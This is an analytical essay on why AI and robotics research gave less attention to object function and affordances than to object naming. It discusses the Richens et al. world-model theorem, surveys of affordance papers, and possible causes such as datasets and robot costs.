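Rodney Brooks made the classic argument against the need for representation in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *General agents contain world models* as the view that the world is its own best model. On this view, intelligent behaviour can emerge from a loop of sensing and reacting, and the agent doesn't need an internal description of its surroundings because it can always look again.

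Many robot vacuum cleaners have a sensor underneath that measures the distance to the floor, and they back away when that distance suddenly grows. They avoid falling downstairs without representing stairs, falling or injury, which suggests that avoiding a cliff does not require knowledge of what cliffs afford.

Some animals also seem to manage with very little modelling of the world. *Grounded world models* discusses the worm *C. elegans*, which has fewer than 400 neurons. Most of the variation in their activity reflects a largely built-in system for sequencing the worm's own movements, and recordings show this pattern even when the worm can't move. The worm has a model of sorts, mainly of its own movements, with very little about its surroundings.

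Systems trained end to end, such as GEN-1.5, have no hand-designed world model, and they are the best modern evidence for Brooks's view. Richens and colleagues concede that the success of such systems has largely confirmed it.

The vacuum cleaner's reflex works because its sensor can detect the missing floor at the moment it matters. The same machine may push a toy over the top step, since the sensor measures only the floor beneath the machine. To avoid that, it would need some way to predict what will happen to the toy, because looking again after the toy has fallen is too late. Brooks's argument is therefore strongest for skills in which what can be sensed at each moment is enough to choose the next action.

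### A model inside every capable agent

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to settle by proof whether an agent needs a model. Their theorem concerns an agent that can reach many different goals. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, which takes a fixed series of steps, or find an engineer. To choose well, it has to compare the chance that the repair works with the chance of finding an engineer.

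The theorem assumes the following.

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can always tell which one it is in.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and the odds of what each action leads to never change.
- The agent can pursue goals made of up to *n* sub-goals in sequence, including either-or goals like the maintenance robot's. For each one, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

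Under these conditions, an observer can reconstruct the probabilities of what the agent's actions do from its choices alone, by offering it a series of either-or goals. Suppose that pushing a stool makes it slide nine times in ten, and that the agent will push it 20 times. Offered a choice between "it slides at least 18 times" and "it slides at most 17 times", a good agent will choose the first, which has a 68 per cent chance. Offered "at least 19" or "at most 18", it will choose the second, because 19 or more slides has only a 39 per cent chance. This switch shows that the probability is close to 18 in 20.

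If *P* is the true probability of an outcome, the error in the reconstructed probability is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

With δ at 0.1, the limits for a common outcome and a rare one are:

| Sub-goals the agent can handle (*n*) | Outcome with probability 0.9 | Outcome with probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.149 | 0.049 |
| 50 | 0.064 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.005 |

An agent that handles longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. The method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and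 to agents that can't observe their whole environment, which removes one of the least realistic assumptions.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next step needs no such model, and that no method could extract one from its choices. This exception fits Brooks's position rather well, because the vacuum cleaner's reflex is that kind of skill.

For anything longer, the theorem appears to rule out agents with no model at all, but it does not show that agents need an explicit one. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes the model, and they make no claim about whether the agent uses it to plan. A network trained end to end could satisfy the theorem without containing a single readable rule. Khetarpal and colleagues' later result on partial world models has the same limit. Someone who trains such networks can accept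 all this, since it implies that a good enough network will have picked up the model during training.

Richens and colleagues nevertheless take the theorem as a reason to build explicit models, which engineers can train directly and use for planning. *ARC-AGI-3* gives this practical argument some support for unfamiliar worlds, where an agent has only a few dozen moves to learn from. The case for an explicit model is weaker in a familiar kitchen, where hundreds of thousands of hours of recorded work are available for training.

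The model in the theorem also covers only effects, as the qualitative models of the kettle do, and not what anything is for. A purpose would enter only through the goals that somebody gives the agent. The theorem therefore supports an implicit representation of affordances but does not address function.

The theorem's guarantee is also weak for rare outcomes, which matters because some of them are harmful. If a full pan slips from the gripper one time in a hundred, an agent that handles goals with 50 sub-goals in a row could be wrong about that probability by 0.021, about twice its true value. The agent might in effect treat the slip as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. The theorem guarantees an error of no more than a tenth of the true value only if the agent can handle goals with about 22,000 sub-goals in a row.

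## Why AI research gave function less attention than categories

AI researchers spent much more effort on naming objects than on representing what objects do, which is odd if robots need to know this. Ho complained in 2022 that the field had given function and affordance only "sporadic and sparse" attention, far less than object categorisation or language processing.

Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2020) had already made a similar complaint about computer vision in *Dark, Beyond Deep*. They argued that researchers had mostly asked what is in a picture and where it is, and had turned most tasks into classification. They wanted the field to also study functionality, physics, intent, causality and utility (how much somebody values an outcome). One of their pictures shows a kettle, an upside-down ketchup bottle and a dog that seems to float. A person can tell that water is about to come out of the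 kettle, that somebody stood the bottle on its cap so the ketchup would run down, and that there must be a glass table under the dog. Zhu and colleagues call this information the "dark matter" of vision because the pixels don't show it directly.

Ho also compares functionality to dark matter, and cites the 96 per cent of the universe made up of dark matter and dark energy to argue that functionality is important. That figure comes from cosmology and has no bearing on vision. Supporting the complaint that AI research gave function too little attention requires evidence about what researchers worked on.

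### How small was the field?

Ho grants that a "slew of papers" on functionality followed from the 2000s, after a hiatus, and cites a dozen of them. The real number was much larger, at least for affordances. On the last day of 2016, Zech, Haller and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Models of Affordance in Robotics*, searched four digital libraries for papers that contained both "affordance" and "robot". They got 1,980 hits. Reading the titles cut these to 987, reading the abstracts cut them to 398, and reading the papers left 146 that proposed a new model of affordances or properly re-evaluated an old one. Sorted by date, the 146 look like this:

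| Years | Papers |
|---|---|
| 1996–1999 | 4 |
| 2000–2006 | 13 |
| 2007–2011 | 49 |
| 2012–2016 | 80 |

The growth is clear, but the totals are hard to interpret. The search would mostly miss work like GRUFF, which its makers described in terms of function, and any vision paper that never mentions robots. Zech and colleagues also left out very short papers and papers that merely applied an existing model. But they could rule out four fifths of the hits as irrelevant from the title or abstract alone, so a raw keyword count would be far too high.

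Other surveys also show that researchers did not ignore the subject. Ardón and colleagues collected 152 papers from 2003 to 2020, though many are also on the earlier list, so the totals can't be added. Hassanin and colleagues chart a rise in papers on visual affordances between 2014 and 2017.

But Ho's complaint is about share, and robotics as a whole was growing. *The Sustainability Gap in Robotics* (2026) counted 80 robotics papers on the main preprint server in the first quarter of 2015 and over 3,100 in the first quarter of 2026. That is a 39-fold rise, so a topic needed 39 times as many papers just to keep its share. The survey describes the total as doubling about every three years, but its own figures work out closer to every two. Some of the rise presumably comes from roboticists becoming more likely to post preprints.

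There seems to be no good year-by-year count comparing papers on object function with papers on naming objects. Such a count would have to include work on affordances and work that uses other terms. The indirect signs suggest a modest field. Ardón and colleagues found 11 public affordance datasets in 2021, whereas a 2016 summary had already listed more than 30 for grasping alone. Ardón and colleagues also found only four public workshops on affordances in robotics, all between 2014 and 2019.

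As late as June 2026, Ma and colleagues wrote that the ability of AI models to use physical tools "remains largely unexplored". They contrasted it with the use of software tools, such as booking flights or querying databases, and with robot navigation and simple object handling. Authors have an incentive to call their own subject neglected. Ma and colleagues also called their benchmark the first dedicated to physical tool use, although PhysToolBench had tested 32 models on much the same ability the year before.

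Their stronger, more specific criticism is that two well-known robot models, PaLM-E and RT-2, mainly pick objects up and put them down, so the objects are only things to move. RoboTool, a system in which robots did use objects creatively, was tested on six tasks.

Ho's claim is probably right about function's share of AI research, at least until the last few years, but too strong about the absolute amount of work. By 2016 a steady minority of researchers worked on affordances. It is harder to explain why more of them didn't.

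### No single right answer

Ho suggests that function got less attention because it is harder. A classifier takes in a picture and outputs a name, while a functional concept has many parts and connects to goals, motives and causes.

Hassanin and colleagues make the point with labels. In ordinary classification each object gets one label, but a bed is for sitting on and lying on, and a cup is first graspable, then liftable, then pourable. Even this leaves things out. Apicella, Xompero and Cavallaro (2025), in *Visual Affordances*, set out what a complete problem would look like:

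*f*(*x*, *T*, *e*) → {*a*, *o*, *S*, *P*}

The inputs are the view of the scene *x*, the task *T* and a description *e* of the robot's hand. The outputs are the action *a*, the object *o*, the region *S* to touch and the pose *P* of the hand. They argue that without the task or the hand, the problem has too many possible answers to be useful to a robot. A gripper that opens to 5.5 centimetres can grip the side of a 5-centimetre cup, but one that opens to 2.5 centimetres can only pinch the rim. Someone who wants to drive a screw should hold the screwdriver by its handle, while someone tidying the kitchen can pick it up anywhere.

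Labelling what objects can be used for takes far more work than labelling their categories. An annotator can name 50 objects with 50 labels, but recording whether each of three grippers can perform each of 15 actions with each object takes 2,250 judgements. The number rises further if the judgements also depend on the task.

Results on affordances are hard to compare, as we would expect if this explanation is right. According to Apicella and colleagues, researchers split the problem into separate tasks, such as detecting grasps or marking regions, and redefined affordance for each. They think the resulting comparisons are unfair and unreliable. Ardón and colleagues likewise found little direct comparison between methods for different applications. This matters because a graduate student choosing a topic can see scores on a naming benchmark rise every year, but has no comparably clear measure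 of progress on affordances.

The lack of a single correct answer was a real handicap for research on function, but I don't think it was decisive. A sentence has no single correct translation either, yet Ho says language processing did get attention. Researchers there used rough automatic scores. GRUFF's makers also scored a functional definition in 1991 by comparing its results on 101 shapes with people's judgments.

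### Names had the data

Zhu and colleagues give more importance to large collections of labelled images, which let researchers train neural networks to go directly from pixels to labels. The best known is ImageNet. Its annual contest used over a million labelled photographs, and a neural network won it by a wide margin in 2012. Affordance researchers had no comparable collection. Apicella and colleagues report that most affordance datasets hold a few tens of thousands of images, because people have to mark them by hand. The few with more than 100,000 relied on automatic labels. One of these covered only a single action, grasping objects by the handle, and those made in simulators transferred poorly to real photographs.

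Zhu and colleagues also point to the influence of vision science, where experiments since the 1970s had shown that people grasp the gist of a scene within about 200 milliseconds. This encouraged researchers to treat categorisation as a fast process that goes straight from image to category. Zhu and colleagues think this left out the viewer's purpose. People look at different parts of the same picture depending on whether they have to identify it as a restaurant or, more specifically, a cafeteria. A kitchen can be an indoor scene, a place to cook or a place to chat, depending on what the viewer wants to know.

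The shortage of affordance data was probably both a cause and a result of low interest in function. Whoever paid for a dataset of a million names could have paid for a million affordances instead. Once a large dataset exists, anyone with a computer can compete on it, and their results make the dataset more attractive to other researchers. Nobody has measured how strong this effect was for naming.

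Labels have recently become cheaper, which partly tests the explanation that function got less attention for lack of data. In June 2025 Lee and colleagues released Affogato, with 750,520 affordance maps generated by AI models, and a burst of affordance work followed in 2026. This fits the data explanation, but companies had also become more interested in robots, which could also explain the increase.

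### Names were often good enough

A category name is an easy way to convey an object's function, as Ho noted of people who report seeing a chair. Renaudo, Zech and colleagues (2022), in *Computational models of affordance for robotics*, explain why this works so well for manufactured objects. Chairs look very different from one another, but people group them together because designers make them all for sitting. A network that learns to call them all chairs therefore learns a crude version of their function, even without any labels for sitting.

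Some roboticists use the shortcut on purpose. Song and colleagues describe methods that look up movements associated with the name of an object or part, such as a handle or a lid.

Learning by category seems to make it harder for models to apply their knowledge to new situations. Zech and colleagues recorded whether each model could do this. Of the 15 models that learned affordances for parts of objects, 14 could, compared with 70 of the 104 (67 per cent) that learned them for whole objects. Zech and colleagues attribute the difference to the second group learning one category at a time. With only 15 models in the first group, the true gap could easily be smaller, but the direction makes sense because a robot that knows what a handle is for can use the handle of an object it has never seen.

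For most of AI's commercial history, there was no need to pay for labels describing function. A program that sorts holiday photographs does not use the chairs in them, so spending ten times as much on labels to record which chairs were broken would have been a poor use of money. This suggests that researchers preferred category names to save money rather than because they overlooked function. If so, interest in function should have risen when machines started handling objects, which is roughly what happened. But I know of no record of researchers giving this reason, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

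### Robots are slow

An agent can learn affordances by acting, but this takes time. Of the 146 models that Zech and colleagues classified, 77 learned by exploration, 36 from labelled examples, and the rest from demonstrations or hand-written rules. Zech and colleagues note that exploration is more time-consuming to set up and harder to get working. A robot that keeps learning while it explores takes still more effort, which they say doesn't necessarily lead to more publications.

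A robot that needed 30 seconds for each trial would have to run day and night for about 260 days, without breaking down, to collect as many examples as there are maps in Affogato.

If cost was the problem, other research that depends on robot hardware should have had the same ups and downs. *Tactile Robotics* (2025), a survey of research on the sense of touch, finds a sustained first period from 1980 to 1994, a drop from 1995 to 2009, and rapid growth since 2010. These dates are approximate because the survey relies on review articles, as there are now too many individual papers for a person to read. Still, the pattern is much like the one Ho describes for function, with early work up to the 1990s, then a hiatus, then a wave. Judging by the 146 papers, touch research recovered a few years later than affordance research. A preference for naming things can't explain the lull in touch research,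 and both lulls probably had causes in common, such as money, hardware and the general mood about robots.

The cost of robots can't fully explain the lack of attention, because much of this work needs no robot. Of the 146 models, 54 were evaluated only in simulation or on a fixed benchmark. GRUFF ran on design files. Vision researchers could have shown annotators photographs and asked where a person might sit, but for years very few did.

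### A quarrel about definitions

One possible reason AI research gave function less attention is that psychologists never agreed on what an affordance is. Zech and colleagues list eleven definitions published between 1966 and 2003, six of them from the last three years of that period. Jamone and colleagues add Donald Norman's, from a popular book on design. His definition, probably the one most non-specialists have in mind, includes both what is possible and what a user perceives to be possible.

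Neither David Marr's nor Gibson's theory of vision gave programmers support for storing affordances in a computer's memory. Marr, whose account shaped much of the work on computer vision, held that the visual system builds a series of increasingly complete sketches of an object and then recognises it. Jamone and colleagues observe that this leaves little room for properties defined relative to the viewer's body. Gibson did care about those properties, but held that animals perceive them directly. His followers continued to resist the idea of storing them, and as late as 2007 Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey argued that robots did not need internal representations of affordances.

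The dispute over definitions does not seem to have held the field back, since the number of papers jumped in 2007, when the dispute was still unsettled and shortly after the period when new definitions appeared most often. Zech and colleagues remark that robotics research was "apparently unaffected by these controversies". They guess that roboticists found the idea of affordances useful and dropped the part about direct perception. Most of the models they reviewed extract features from sensor data and build an internal representation, which machine learning makes easy.

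The quarrel may have put off a few people in the 1980s, but it poorly explains the overall amount of work. It also explains little of the confusion over benchmarks, which Apicella and colleagues attribute to engineers dividing the task differently.

### The same work under other names

A search for the word "affordance" misses research that uses the idea without the term. Renaudo and colleagues point to the reactive robots of Rodney Brooks and Ronald Arkin, which drew on Gibson's kind of psychology without mentioning affordances. They also summarise a paper by Roberts and colleagues on six recent projects with walking robots. The designers of those robots built controllers that exploit the ways a leg can use the ground, in effect designing for affordances without writing any down.

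Song and colleagues describe systems that score every pixel of an image by how good a place it would be to pick something up. These scores form an affordance map. Learned world models and SayCan's value functions are other examples. If all of these count as work on affordances, the topic has been one of the main concerns of robotics for decades.

Every robot that touches anything must be sensitive to some affordance, so I'm wary of counting all such work as research on function. By that standard, nobody could have neglected the subject. A useful test is whether the work deals with what an action is for. Apicella and colleagues find that most grasping methods do not, because they treat grasping as a way to pick an object up and ignore the different tasks a grasp might serve. For example, a robot can lift a mug with two fingers inside the rim, but its fingers then occupy the space meant for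 coffee.

So relabelling goes a long way towards answering the charge that AI neglected affordances. It does much less to answer the charge about function.

### Scale instead of theory

The newest explanation is that AI turned out not to need a theory of function. *Physical AI* (2026) explains why current robot developers train one large model and reuse it: the variety of objects and tasks is unbounded, so engineers can't build each skill separately. Vision-language-action models now dominate the field for this reason. This approach gives up hand-built knowledge, such as an entry for Support in Ho's notation or a fifth branch in GRUFF's tree of chairs.

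Zhu and colleagues criticised the field for using "big data" for "small tasks", meaning millions of labels to train a classifier that did one thing. They recommended small data for big tasks, with common sense filling in for the missing examples. Since 2020, companies have instead mostly used big data for big tasks, as with the half a million hours of recorded work used to train GEN-1.

But scale can't have caused a hiatus that began in the 1990s, before large general models existed. It hasn't ended interest in affordances, either. Three groups added an affordance step to vision-language-action models in 2026, and *AFUN* (2026) aims at a foundation model for affordances, even though such large general models were supposed to make a separate treatment pointless. However, these projects build a learned map or feature, and none of them offers a theory of what things are for.

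### What fits the timing

A constant factor, such as the difficulty of the subject, can explain why interest was low but not why it changed. Three changes need explaining: the quiet years of the late 1990s, the growth from 2007 to 2016, and the recent burst. The only evidence for the burst is the run of new datasets, benchmarks and models, because no count covers 2025 and 2026.

| Explanation | Quiet late 1990s | Growth, 2007–2016 | Burst, 2025–2026 |
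|---|---|---|---|
| No single right answer | No | No | Partly, since models now accept any phrase |
| Large datasets of names | No, they came later | No | Yes, labels for affordances became cheap |
| Names were good enough | Partly | Partly, as more robots handled objects | Yes |
| Robots are slow | Yes | Partly | Yes, with human recordings and better simulators |
| Quarrel over definitions | No | No | No |
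| Other names | Partly | No | No |
| Scale instead of theory | No | No | No, it predicts a decline |

The cost of robots and their data is the strongest of these explanations. It is the only one that fits the lull, which also occurred in touch research, and it fits a recovery as data got cheaper. I am perhaps two-thirds confident that it was the main reason affordance learning in robots received little attention.

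For vision, the dataset explanation seems more likely, though not in its usual form. Large datasets of named objects could have made research on naming grow so much faster that function's share of papers shrank. They can't have caused the quiet 1990s, and affordance papers still increased after 2012. Confirming the explanation would require the missing count of papers, done separately for vision and robotics. The dataset explanation predicts that function's share of vision papers fell after 2012, while the robot explanation predicts little change in that share.

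The thrift explanation would fit nearly any evidence, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. I still find it the most natural account of why companies, as opposed to academics, cared so little about function for so long.

### Neglecting an ability and neglecting a theory

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two complaints. One is that AI researchers didn't try to build machines that can use objects. The other is that they didn't try to work out explicitly what it means for an object to have a use.

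In general, AI research no longer neglects the function of objects. The models that dominate robot manipulation are built to use objects, and Song and colleagues treat affordance learning as a standard branch of the subject, with geometric, visual, semantic and multimodal varieties. Gaps remain, including choosing among several tools, which Ma and colleagues tested, and recognizing broken ones.

The second complaint holds up much better and is closer to what Ho had in mind. Ho credits several papers from the 2000s onwards with capturing important aspects of function, but objects that none offers a general framework. Ho says the same of qualitative physics, where decades of work produced many schemes for particular problems but no consensus on a general one.

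Explicit knowledge was rare even in research that used the word "affordance". Of the 146 models that Zech and colleagues reviewed, 32 used affordances for planning and only three used them for language, where a robot might have had to state what an object was for. Eight relied on affordance knowledge written by hand. The surveys are also mostly about affordances, although Hassanin and colleagues devote one of the two main parts of theirs to methods for understanding function. They give the example of finding a socket that will charge a laptop, but a program could do that without any general account of what makes something a charging socket.

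Giving function less attention may not have been a mistake. Machine translation became very good while linguists still disagreed about meaning, and robots may likewise learn to use kitchens without an agreed account of function. Ho's case depends on function being different from translation because a robot that encounters an unfamiliar tool may have no examples to draw on.
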